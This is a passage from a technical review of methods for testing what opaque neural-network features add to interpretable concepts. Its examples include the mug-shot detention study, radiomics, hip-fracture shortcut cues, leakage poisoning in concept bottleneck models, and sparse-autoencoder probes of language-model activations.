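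With all these variables in the regression, the score's coefficient is 0.617, about 14 times its standard error, so by the Wald test described earlier, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If two defendants are alike on the other variables but one's score is 10 percentage points higher, that defendant is about 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail. More flexible regressions gave similar results, so the score is unlikely to be just a nonlinear function of the known factors.

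The regressions also contain a case of dilution. Being male raises the estimated chance of detention by 9.4 percentage points when the network's score is left out, but by only 2.3 when it is included. This is because the network can distinguish men from women in the photographs, and its score already reflects most of the difference in detention between them.

None of these regressions includes the charge or the prior record, so they show only that the photograph adds information beyond demographics and known facial traits, not beyond everything in the court file.

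### Naming the signal and testing again

To find out what the score reflects, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed pictures that differed in little besides the score. Two real mug shots differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the judge, so the researchers trained a second network to generate realistic synthetic ones. They then altered a synthetic face in small steps until its predicted chance of detention had risen or fallen. In one example, it rose from 13% to 41%. They first tried the method on age. People shown pairs of faces altered to look older or younger picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

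For detention, 54 people each saw 50 pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted risk, and learned the answer after each guess. They began near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% said the difference was how well-groomed the person looked. Another 343 people then rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale.

For the second round, the researchers retrained the predictor on pairs of one detained and one released defendant with equal grooming ratings, so that grooming could no longer help it. About 22% of the comments then described how wide or full the face was, a feature the researchers call "heavy-faced". The detention rate was 2.0 points lower for each standard deviation increase in grooming and 2.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in heavy-facedness.

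#### How much the two names recover

Adding both features to the known factors and guesses gives an AUC of 0.601, and adding the score as well raises it to 0.637. The score therefore still contributes. In a linear regression, the part of R² that only the score supplies is

coefficient² × variance of the score that the other variables cannot predict / variance of the decision

The named features lower the score's coefficient from 0.617 to 0.584. They also lower the share of its variation that the other variables cannot predict, from 77.7% to 72.7%. The score's separate contribution is therefore

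(0.584 / 0.617)² × (0.727 / 0.777) = 0.84

of what it was before. The two features recover about a sixth of the added signal, and the remaining five-sixths has no name. Ludwig and Mullainathan give a more favourable comparison. On their own, the two features explain 28% as much of the judges' decisions as all the named variables and guesses together. Both figures are correct, but theirs does not measure how much of the network's added signal people can now describe.

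Some of the remainder may still be grooming, because people disagree about it. Two raters' scores for the same photograph have a correlation of only 0.14. Each photograph in the main test had about 11 ratings, and the average of 11 such ratings has a reliability of

11 × 0.14 / (1 + 10 × 0.14) = 0.64

so about a third of the variation in the recorded feature is noise. Recorded grooming explains 2.5% of the variation in the network's score. Dividing by the reliability raises this to 3.9%, so perfect ratings would still leave most of the score unexplained.

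People's ratings of how heavy a face looks also predict detention when the regression includes the network's score, even though the network had every pixel of the photograph. The network evidently learned this feature imperfectly from a limited number of cases. The remaining coefficient on grooming was too small to distinguish from zero.

#### What a name can separate

Once part of Z has a name, other people can record it as a variable without knowing the score or the outcome. Researchers can then add that variable to C and check whether the gain from Z shrinks, which is the direct test for a missing concept described earlier.

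Other sources of the gain would have produced different results. If people looking at the altered faces had mostly described age, the score would probably have contained more precise information about age than the recorded variable, and recording age better would address this. If the new variable were predictable from C, the concept-only classifier would need more flexibility rather than another concept.

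A shortcut can pass the same statistical test as a missing concept, but people may recognize it as a shortcut once it is named. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention that places with different detention rates may photograph people against different backgrounds. Changing an image's predicted risk would then change its background, and recording the background would shrink the gain just as recording grooming did. A person who reads the label "background" can see that it is not a trait of the defendant, but could not tell this from a list of activations.

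The method cannot reveal a feature that the image generator cannot draw or that people cannot describe. A named feature may also stand in for something else, so the researchers had people rate the mug shots for signs of poverty and mental illness, and controlled for these ratings and for drug charges. Grooming and fullness of face still predicted detention. In an experiment, the researchers randomly varied both features in synthetic mug shots and attached random charges and records. Participants playing the judge more often chose to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. This shows that appearance alone can influence such choices, though the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

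Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked 15 people from a public defender's office and a legal aid society to guess judges' decisions from real mug shots. In 360 cases, the guesses alone explained 1.65% of the variation in decisions, the score alone 1.66%, and both together 3.38%, so the experts' knowledge and the score hardly overlapped. The estimates are rough because there were so few cases, but they suggest that the ordinary volunteers' guesses were a poor substitute for experts' knowledge. They also suggest that a list of concepts should draw on experts before anyone concludes that a network has found something new.

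### Radiomics and deep features

In medical imaging, the explicit features are often radiomics, hundreds of predefined measurements of shape, brightness and texture that software computes from a scan. *Quantitative imaging analysis in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* contrasts these measurements, which a person can trace to formulas, with deep features, which correspond less closely to explainable concepts. But *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes*, a review about patients who receive a shunt through the liver, calls radiomics fairly transparent only at the level of feature families and says that the biological interpretation is often indirect. A texture measurement from a filtered scan is therefore a much weaker example of a concept than a bone spur.

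*CT radiomics with transfer learning features* shows how large such a feature set can be. The study uses both radiomics and deep features to examine deposits of urate crystals, the cause of gout. The researchers computed 1,834 radiomics measurements for each lesion and kept the 1,342 whose averages differed at the 5% level between lesions with and without crystals. If none of the measurements were related to the crystals, about 92 would have passed by chance. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, which left 758, and used a penalised regression to select from those.

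It is harder for deep features to improve on such a set than on ten findings. But the first step can discard useful measurements. A measurement that helps only in combination with another, as in the XOR example, has the same average in both groups and usually fails the screening. Deep features could then recover a signal that was present in the original measurements. The researchers did all the selection on training patients, so the test labels could not influence it. All the patients came from one centre.

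#### Few comparisons measure the gain

Much of this literature compares deep features with radiomics without combining them. *A Comprehensive Review on the Application of Artificial Intelligence* covers 16 studies that predicted whether early lung cancer would return after surgery. Only two used both kinds of feature. One team examined the correlation between the two sets when building its risk models, and the other combined both sets with clinical data and another network. The review rated the methods of six studies excellent, six good and four moderate, but a study could score well without measuring what deep features add.

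*MRI-Based Radiomics for Non-Invasive Prediction of Molecular Biomarkers in Gliomas* reviews 70 studies that predicted the molecular type of a brain tumour from a scan. Radiomics was the main method in 63.5% of the studies and deep learning in 36.5%. According to the review, the deep models often predicted better, but the studies had different patients, so the features may not explain the difference in performance. Even on the same patients, a better result for deep features alone would not show that they add information to the interpretable ones, as Hewitt and colleagues' example of ambiguous words illustrates.

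*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Lung Cancer* reports gains from adding deep features to a radiomics signature, and says that models tend to improve again when researchers add a few clinical variables. Adding the clinical variables last doesn't show how much the image features would help a doctor who already has those variables. Suppose clinical variables carry 0.40 bits of information about a patient's outcome, image features carry 0.10, and both together carry 0.45. Adding the clinical variables last gains 0.35 bits, but adding the image features last gains only 0.05.

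The liver review says that hybrid models need particularly careful independent validation, calibration and ablation (removing one set of inputs and measuring performance again). It warns that deep features are sensitive to changes in how hospitals collect their data. One of the models it describes combines clinical scores, radiomics and deep features.

Validation at a second hospital should therefore include the ablation. Suppose a hybrid's AUC falls from 0.85 at the first hospital to 0.80 at the second, a drop many readers would accept. If a model with only the clinical variables scores 0.79 at the first and 0.81 at the second, the change in AUC from adding deep features has gone from a gain of 0.06 to a loss of 0.01. The hybrid still performs fairly well only because the clinical variables do, and reporting its AUC alone would hide that the deep features didn't help at the second hospital.

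### Missing outcomes and unpublished results

A larger sample does not help if the outcome is missing for a particular kind of case. The court data include the judge's decision for every defendant, so missing outcomes do not affect the test of whether the mug shot predicts that decision. They do affect any test of whether judges are right to use the face. The data show rearrests only for the 77% of defendants whom judges released, because detained defendants have little opportunity to be arrested again. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

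Ludwig and Mullainathan estimate how large the missing part would have to be. A rise of one unit in the mug-shot score goes with a rise of 0.696 in the detention rate, and a rise of one unit in predicted rearrest risk goes with a rise of 0.610. If judges used the face only as a guide to risk, one unit of the score would have to represent 0.696 / 0.610 = 1.14 units of risk. Among released defendants it represented 0.613. For the average over everyone to reach 1.14, the figure among detained defendants would have to be 2.88, since

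0.767 × 0.613 + 0.233 × 2.88 = 1.14

That is nearly five times the figure for released defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider it implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making errors. The calculation makes it hard to argue that judges use the face only to assess risk, but it relies on a judgement about people whose outcomes nobody observed. Judges also hear police accounts and statements in court that are not in the data. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime because police decide whom to arrest and may be influenced by the same faces.

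Hospital data have similar gaps. If doctors order a biopsy only when a scan worries them, testing deep features on patients with biopsy results provides little evidence about patients whose scans looked harmless.

Noisy expert grades cause a different problem when they serve as the label. If the radiologist who used the older X-ray machine in the earlier shortcut example graded knees higher than her colleagues did, identifying the machine could help predict the grade even if patients at every hospital were equally ill. This would improve predictions of the recorded grade but not of the disease. Using patients' reports of pain as the label, as in the knee study, avoids the effect of radiologists' grading habits, but patients also differ in how they rate the same pain.

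Published gains are probably too large on average, because null results are harder to publish and small studies need a lucky result to reach significance. Suppose deep features add 0.005 nats to the clinical variables, and many hospitals each test them on 200 patients. With the standard deviation of 0.25 from the earlier worked example, the standard error is 0.018, so an estimate has to exceed 0.035 to be significant. If journals publish only the significant gains, every published gain will be at least about seven times the true one. A review that averages these gains will also be too high, even if the reviewers carefully score each study's methods.

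Ludwig and Mullainathan say they ran many models while writing the court study article, and some may have looked good on the 9,604 cases by luck. Testing the models on the cases they kept unopened could detect this. It would not show how many other teams tried a network on their own records, found no gain and never wrote it up.

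## Tests for shortcuts

Holding out test cases until the end protects researchers from lucky results but not from shortcuts. If the test cases come from the same hospitals as the training cases, a shortcut that predicts the label in the training cases predicts it equally well in the test cases.

Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients. At hospital A, 40% of patients have the disease, and at hospital B, 10% do. The concepts carry no information about the disease, and Z encodes only which hospital took the X-ray. Overall, 25% of patients are ill, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty is 0.971 bits within hospital A and 0.469 within hospital B, or 0.720 on average, so

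I(Y; Z | C) = 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits

The AUC also improves. Hospital A has 80% of the ill patients and 40% of the healthy ones. A random ill patient therefore scores higher than a random healthy one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Ties count as half:

AUC = 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70

Within each hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.50.

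This gain would pass all the statistical tests described earlier. With 1,000 test patients, the gain is 0.063 nats with a standard error of 0.011. No concept-only classifier can recover it, shuffling Z removes it, and new random splits reproduce it. The tests are correct, because Z does add information about these patients. But if a specialist clinic moves from A to B and the two disease rates swap, the AUC falls to 0.30 and the log-loss rises to 1.11 bits. A classifier that ignores Z and gives everyone a 25% risk has a log-loss of 0.81 bits.

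### Hip fractures and hospital routines

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked for such cues in about 23,600 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. Only 3% showed a fracture. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 activations, which the researchers compressed to ten numbers. They also had explicit variables describing the patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and the hospital process (including the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority).

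| Inputs | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient variables | 0.79 |
| Hospital-process variables | 0.89 |
| Image and patient variables | 0.86 |
| Patient and process variables | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.91 |

The image seems to add a lot when C contains only the patient variables, raising the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86. But the process variables, which capture the hospital's routines, predict fractures better than the image does, and adding the image to those variables alone brought no improvement (p = 0.97). When C contains both kinds of variable, the image raises the AUC by 0.04. Part of that gain is due to a weak baseline, since adding the patient variables to the process variables had lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.87. The gain over the best model without the image is 0.02.

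The activations also contained a great deal of information about the hospital's routines. They identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and priority orders with 0.79. To find out how much the fracture predictions depended on such information, Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets. For each of 207 X-rays with a fracture, they chose one without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible on certain variables. They then tested the image-only classifier, without retraining it:

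| Variables matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier may have done no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it predicted fractures indirectly, through the other variables. The results support this conclusion about the classifier, but the activations could still contain some sign of a fracture. A classifier trained on unmatched X-rays may give most of its weight to the scanner and very little to a weaker sign of the fracture itself. Retraining it on matched X-rays would test for such a sign.

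That distinction may also explain why the image still helped the model with all three inputs, since training could give the activations new weights once the other variables were included. Alternatively, the image may have made up for poor records. For example, the researchers had to estimate body mass index for patients who were missing it, and an X-ray gives some indication of body size.

The result applies to one weak image model. It had only 572 fracture X-rays to learn from, and shrinking each image to 299 by 299 pixels may have erased fine fracture lines. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching for a stronger detector that William Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, which cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept a much higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Fewer variables were available for matching in the Australian data, but the result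 shows that a detector can still identify fractures accurately after matching.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

A cue that works reliably at one hospital can still mislead the doctors there. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the network detects the fall from the choice of scanner, so its score already includes the tripling. A doctor who knows about the fall and treats the score as independent evidence will triple the odds again, making them nine times as high instead of three.

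Badgeley and colleagues simulated this doctor with a formula that combines the image score and the other variables as if they were independent. Its AUC was 0.84 with the patient variables, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both inputs together. When the process variables were added, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. The loss is small, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Counting evidence twice also makes the predicted risks too extreme, which AUC can miss because the ranking may not change.

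They think it doesn't matter whether anyone knows that a fully autonomous system uses such variables. That is reasonable only while the hospital's routines stay the same. A new scanner or a different rule for priority orders could break the association without anyone realising that the system depended on it.

### Adding suspected cues to the concepts

If researchers suspect a cue and have a record of it, they can add it to both classifiers as a nuisance variable, S, and estimate

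I(Y; Z | C, S)

In the two-hospital example, this is zero because everyone at the same hospital has the same Z. The method needs no new patients, but it cannot remove a cue that nobody recorded.

It also partly fails if the record contains errors, for the same reason that subjective heat ratings failed to remove the effect of temperature in Westfall and Yarkoni's simulation. Suppose the records name the wrong hospital for a random 10% of patients at each site. The disease rates are then 37% and 13% for the two recorded hospitals, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.754 bits. Z lowers it to 0.720, so Z still adds 0.034 bits, more than a third of the original gain, even though it encodes only the hospital.

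Adding too many variables to S can make a legitimate feature look like a shortcut. A doctor may mark an X-ray as a priority because the patient's leg looks deformed, which often indicates a broken hip. Once priority is in S, a feature in Z that detects the deformity adds less, even though it responds to the injury itself. The hospital may want to exclude priority because other hospitals use it differently, but a smaller gain from Z after adding priority does not prove that Z contains a shortcut.

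### Matching and reweighting

Matching and reweighting remove the association between S and the label from the test set. In the example with two hospitals, a researcher could give each patient the weight

P(Y) / P(Y | S)

An ill patient from A gets a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, and an ill patient from B gets 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. Healthy patients get 1.25 at A and 0.83 at B. After weighting, 25% of patients at each hospital are ill, so Z no longer predicts the disease. The unequal weights reduce precision. 1,000 weighted patients give about as much precision as 853 unweighted patients. With many variables, some groups may contain hardly any ill patients, and a few very large weights can then dominate the result.

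Matching can also remove real signal. Suppose Z measures how thin a patient's bones are, which directly affects fracture risk and has a correlation of 0.8 with age. Among people of the same age, only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variation in bone thickness remains, so a classifier based on Z would perform worse on age-matched patients. The matched test would correctly show that Z adds less to age than its overall performance suggests, but that would not be a reason to avoid using bone thickness.

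It may also be unclear which matched variable caused a drop. In the hip study, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the researchers matched on body mass index, pain and falls as well as age and sex. The classifier may have been relying on these patient characteristics or on a cue from the scanner, because the matching also equalised the odds of a fracture on the two most common scanners.

### Leaving out whole hospitals

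With data from several hospitals, researchers can train both classifiers on all but one hospital, test them on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. They don't need to guess in advance which cue a classifier might be using as a shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues report that in their earlier work on data from several hospitals, networks learned to recognise the hospital and used it to detect disease, which made their performance inconsistent at new hospitals.

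This test can't detect a shortcut that all the hospitals share. If they all use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, the look of a portable X-ray predicts serious illness at every site until that practice changes. The number of hospitals also limits the test's precision. Ten thousand patients from four hospitals provide only four observations of how the gain varies between hospitals.

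A drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove a shortcut either. Suppose Z detects a real sign that appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and 40% of patients at the training hospital are ill. The classifier learns to predict a risk of 73% with the sign and 14% without it. At a hospital where only 10% of patients are ill, the correct risks are 31% and 3%. The AUC is 0.80 at both hospitals, but the log-loss at the new one is 0.59 bits, worse than the 0.47 bits from predicting the local rate of 10% for everyone.

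The classifier ranks patients as well as before, but its probabilities are miscalibrated. The odds of disease are 2 to 3 at the training hospital and 1 to 9 at the new one, so dividing all its predicted odds by six corrects them. The log-loss then falls to 0.36 bits, and the gain from Z is 0.10 bits. Before comparing the two classifiers' log-losses, researchers should therefore adjust both to the local disease rate, using patients who are not in the test set.

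The AUC can also fall because the new hospital's patients are different. If they have milder disease and only half of the ill patients show the sign, the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.65 without any shortcut. Comparing patients with disease of similar severity helps to identify this cause. The concept-only classifier also helps, because milder disease usually makes the concepts harder to detect too. If that classifier keeps its accuracy and only the gain from Z disappears, a shortcut becomes more likely.

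### Predicting the hospital from the activations

Before collecting data from a new hospital, researchers can check whether Z helps identify which existing hospital the data came from. They train one classifier to predict the hospital from C and another to predict it from C and Z. If the second classifier does no better, Z is unlikely to contain a usable shortcut based on the hospital.

A positive result is harder to interpret, because hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are. Mutual information is symmetric, so if the hospital gives 0.091 bits about the disease, the disease gives the same amount about the hospital. Even a Z that perfectly measured only the disease would therefore help to predict the hospital. Making the comparison separately for ill and healthy patients removes this effect, though differences in severity may remain.

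Even then, the test shows only that the features contain the cue, not that the classifier uses it. The hip activations identified the scanner almost perfectly, but only the matched test sets showed that the fracture classifier depended on patient and process variables. The test can also miss cues that vary within a hospital, such as which technician took the X-ray.

### Masking and changing the background

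With images, researchers can also cover the relevant region, such as the hip in every X-ray, then compute Z from what remains and retrain the hybrid. Any gain over the concept-only classifier must then come from outside the hip. Badgeley and colleagues note that misleading cues can appear at the edge of an X-ray, outside the patient's body, and suggest that cropping to the hip may have protected the Australian detector from them.

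Testing a classifier with the hip covered can miss a shortcut inside the covered region. A scanner's noise affects the whole image, so cropping to the hip doesn't remove it. The test can also give a false alarm. A broken hip may change the position of the leg, so a classifier that still works with the hip covered may be using a real consequence of the fracture. The mask can also reveal the diagnosis if its size or position depends on where someone saw a fracture. Using the same shape for every patient avoids this.

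Changing a photograph's background while leaving the object intact breaks the usual association between the two. Koh and colleagues did this for birds in TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background predicts the species during training but not in the final test. This directly measures how much a network relies on the background, but it covers only the cue the researchers chose to change, and the network may respond to the unnatural edges of a pasted bird. Some backgrounds are also useful evidence, since ducks spend more time on water than woodpeckers do.

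### Penalties do not single out shortcuts

A simple way to try to prevent shortcuts is to penalise the weights on Z. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses a linear classifier whose inputs are known concepts and the features of a pretrained network. These features mix shortcuts with real causes that are missing from the concept list.

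One common penalty, L1, adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to keep few features. If a real cause and a shortcut are perfectly correlated in the training data, L1 may keep the shortcut and drop the cause. The ridge penalty tends to shrink real causes along with shortcuts.

Hong and colleagues also state that the ridge penalty never makes the weight on a shortcut larger. A small example contradicts this. Let the label be y = u, where u is a real cause, and let s be a shortcut whose correlation with u is 0.9. Both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty and with plenty of data, the weights are 1 on u and 0 on s. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, they are

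u: (1.1 − 0.9²) / (1.1² − 0.9²) = 0.725

s: (1.1 × 0.9 − 0.9) / (1.1² − 0.9²) = 0.225

The penalty has made the classifier rely on the shortcut, because two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight. Hong and colleagues prove that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of features, but this doesn't guarantee that each feature's own weight shrinks. Penalties on Z are still useful against overfitting, but a developer who applies one needs to test for shortcuts afterwards.

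### Corrections under distribution shift

A hybrid might seem safe at a new site if a person can correct its concepts there. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by adding random black and white specks to photographs the models had not seen. The birds remained recognisable to people. They then replaced more and more of the predicted concepts with true ones. These are the accuracies on CUB with all 112 concepts, averaged over three training runs:

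| Model | Clean photos | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy photos | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc, concepts only | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc, with residual | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

The noise ruined all three models' predictions. Correcting the concepts fully restored the performance of the standard bottleneck and the post-hoc model without a residual, because their label predictors then received nothing that depended on the noisy photograph. The model with a residual recovered only to 50.3%. With corrected concepts, the residual had raised performance by nearly five points on clean photographs, but it lowered it by 33 on noisy ones. The last figure had a standard deviation of almost ten points across the three runs, but the difference is much larger than that.

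Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. When the photograph is unlike those in training, the side channel's activations take unfamiliar values, which still affect the prediction after a correction. The researchers propose that, at a minimum, a model should be as accurate after a correction as the best classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. Most of the side-channel models they tested did not meet this standard on noisy images.

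Their own design, MixCEM, represents a concept by a fixed vector plus a residual that depends on the photograph:

concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × residual

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept, and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. The model keeps 71% of the residual when p is 95%, 12% when p is 70%, and none when p is 50%. Noisy photographs make the concept predictions less certain, so the residual shrinks. During training, the model also learns to predict the label from the fixed vectors and true concepts alone.

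On noisy animal photographs with only 10% of the concepts listed, MixCEM was up to 48 percentage points more accurate after corrections than the earlier concept embedding model. Without corrections, on bird photographs with an incomplete concept list and 5% noise, MixCEM identified the species in 30% of photographs and the concept embedding model in 24%, down from about 74.5% for both on clean photographs. The researchers acknowledge that corrections require a person who can still see the concept.

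Unlike noise of this kind, which makes the activations fail because the photograph looks unfamiliar, a shortcut can fail on a photograph that looks normal. For example, if the disease rates at hospitals A and B swap, new X-rays still look like the old ones. The concept predictions stay confident, so MixCEM's uncertainty rule would leave the residual on.

The tests on TravelingBirds are therefore more relevant to shortcuts. With an incomplete concept list, MixCEM did best once the backgrounds no longer matched the species. After all the listed concepts were corrected, it beat another embedding model, trained specifically to respond to corrections, by more than ten points. With the complete list and no corrections, however, the standard bottleneck, the probabilistic model and a hybrid with unlabelled units did better than MixCEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed concept representations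 keep background information out. That cannot explain why the hybrid did well, because its unlabelled units can carry background information.

In his later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga lists such failures among the safety objections. But his evidence that a well-trained hybrid responds to corrections comes from photographs similar to those used in training.

### Shortcuts within the concepts

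A readable concept can also be a shortcut. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) demonstrates this with coloured handwritten digits. The concepts are the digit and its colour, and the task is to tell odd numbers from even ones. All the odd digits are green in training, but in the test all the even digits are green.

Every model in the comparison failed on the reversed colours, including the causal model, which was designed to follow cause and effect. Correcting the colour concept made no difference, probably because the networks already predicted it correctly. Correcting the digit raised the causal model's accuracy to about 90%, a larger improvement than for any other model, because its label predictor did not use colour. The other models kept a direct connection from colour to the label.

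The models relied on colour even though it adds no information here once the digit is known, since the digit determines whether the number is odd. Removing colour from the label predictor was not enough to stop the causal model from relying on it, because its network had also learned to use colour when recognising the digit. A developer can find and delete a concept called "colour", but could easily miss that a score called "digit" partly measures colour.

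Concepts that a network discovers without human labels are especially vulnerable to shortcuts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes an experiment with dashboard-camera images in which the learned concepts mostly captured the background and missed red lights and stop lights. Additional training that compared images with each other reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

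Recorded concepts can also contain shortcuts. The Osteoarthritis Initiative data contain zeros for knees that were not assessed, and a classifier can use these zeros to recognise mild cases. This shortcut will fail at a hospital where radiologists assess everyone.

Shortcuts in C also distort the test of Z. If a predicted concept in the earlier example already encodes the hospital, the concept-only classifier has an AUC of 0.70 and Z adds nothing. Someone who looked only at the gain from Z would miss the shortcut. Testing the concept-only classifier within each hospital would reveal it, because the AUC would fall to 0.50.

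## Text classifiers and language-model activations

A text classifier can also combine readable and opaque features. The readable ones might be the words in the text, the number of question marks, or the answer to "does this review complain about slow service?" The opaque ones are the activations of a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Researchers usually read these activations with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from one layer's activations.

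### What context adds to a word

In 2021, Hewitt and colleagues measured what the hidden layers of a language model add to the identity of a word. C was the word's embedding before the model takes the rest of the sentence into account. Nobody can read this embedding directly, but it represents the word itself, which anyone can read. Z was the word's activation vector at a later layer, which also reflects the context. One linear probe received C and Z, and the other received C with zeros in place of Z.

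They compared this method, conditional probing, with the older practice of subtracting the scores of separate probes. The results below, in bits, are for ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two hidden layers:

| Property | Layer 1 minus word | Layer 2 minus word | Added by layer 1 | Added by layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 types) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
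| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The subtraction suggests that the second layer has lost a fifth of the first layer's advantage in predicting parts of speech. Conditional probing finds a much smaller loss. For any layer, the two measures differ by

added information − simple difference = H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | C, Z)

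which is the usable information that the word adds to the layer. For the 17 types, this is 0.02 bits for the first layer and 0.04 for the second. The second layer had therefore lost more of what the word alone reveals, but kept most of what the context reveals. In theory the difference can't be negative, yet for sentiment in the first layer it is −0.01, so gaps of 0.01 bits in this table may be estimation error.

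RoBERTa, a 2019 model with twelve hidden layers, gave a similar result. Measured by subtraction, information about parts of speech faded in the later layers, but the part that the word's embedding lacks lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning on the word also made the layers more alike for grammatical relations, but it didn't change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

Some of the gain may still come from the word itself. A linear probe may not learn every word's usual part of speech from its embedding, and a hidden layer could make that information easier to extract. A table of each word's most common part of speech would be a useful second baseline.

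Later work made the same comparison with other features. For example, Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by measuring what predicted concepts add to a baseline of true concepts. Meanwhile, many language-model researchers began to look for readable features inside the activations, so that both C and Z come from the same network.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

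f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x = W_dec·f + b_dec + e

The numbers in f are the sparse features, also called latents. They far outnumber the activations, but most are zero for any one word. The function σ is non-linear, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the dictionary does not reproduce. Training keeps e small and f sparse. To name a feature, researchers typically show a language model some texts on which the feature is active and ask it what the texts have in common.

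If C is the full list f, then Z can be either the raw activations x or the error e. Anyone who knows f can work out the reconstruction, and adding e to that gives x, so both choices add the same information:

I(Y; e | f) = I(Y; x | f)

They are also equivalent for an unpenalised linear classifier, because x is a linear function of f and e. Conversely, f adds no information about Y once x is known (I(Y; f | x) = 0), and the same is true of any concepts that a network computes from its activations.

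### Adding sparse features to ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse features help someone who already has the raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, places in Manhattan and ungrammatical sentences. Their main experiments used the activations of Google's open language model Gemma-2-9B at the last word or word fragment of each text.

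For each task, the sparse-feature classifier was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 sparse features whose averages differed most between the two classes. The competing methods used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. Each method had ten candidate settings.

They then simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and uses the one with the best validation AUC on new cases, to test whether adding sparse probes to the options improves the test AUC. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, a sparse probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding sparse probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. This can happen because each extra option is another chance to pick a method that did well on the validation cases by luck.

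Kantamneni and colleagues expected readable features to help most when the data were poor. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%. Sparse probes won on validation for up to 40 tasks, but adding them didn't improve the average test result. In a separate comparison, they flipped up to half of the training labels, and a sparse probe again had no meaningful advantage over logistic regression on the raw activations. On eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations, the sparse probes often did worse.

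#### A test in the reverse direction

This experiment adds the sparse features (C) to the raw activations (Z), but a developer of a hybrid classifier wants to know what Z adds to C. The sparse features contain no information about Y beyond what is already in the activations (I(Y; f | x) = 0), so they could have helped only by making that information easier to learn. They didn't help, but this result doesn't show whether the raw activations add anything to the sparse features.

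The direct comparison of the two kinds of probe is more informative. If the family of classifiers can ignore C, then

I_V(Z → Y | C) ≥ H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | Z)

because a classifier with both inputs can do at least as well as one with Z alone. Suppose the log-loss is 0.40 bits with C, 0.30 with Z and 0.28 with both. The lead of Z over C is 0.10, and Z adds 0.12. If the loss with C were 0.29, Z would trail by 0.01 and could still add 0.01. A lead for Z is thus evidence that it adds something, but a deficit is not evidence that it adds nothing.

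Logistic regression on the raw activations beat the sparse probes, on average across tasks, in every setting that Kantamneni and colleagues examined. This suggests that the activations contain signal that the selected features do not. The inference is approximate because the results are AUCs instead of log-losses. It also applies only to the 16 or 128 selected features, not to the tens of thousands in the full dictionary. The sparse probes improved when they were given more features, so some of the missing signal was probably in the discarded features.

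The signal can also be spread across several features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the example of a linear autoencoder with two independent features of equal variance, where the first feature determines a score. Rotating both features by 45 degrees leaves every reconstruction unchanged, and a probe that uses both still predicts the score perfectly. But each feature alone now explains only half of the score's variation. Raw activations would then add a lot to a classifier that uses one of the features, but nothing to a classifier that uses both.

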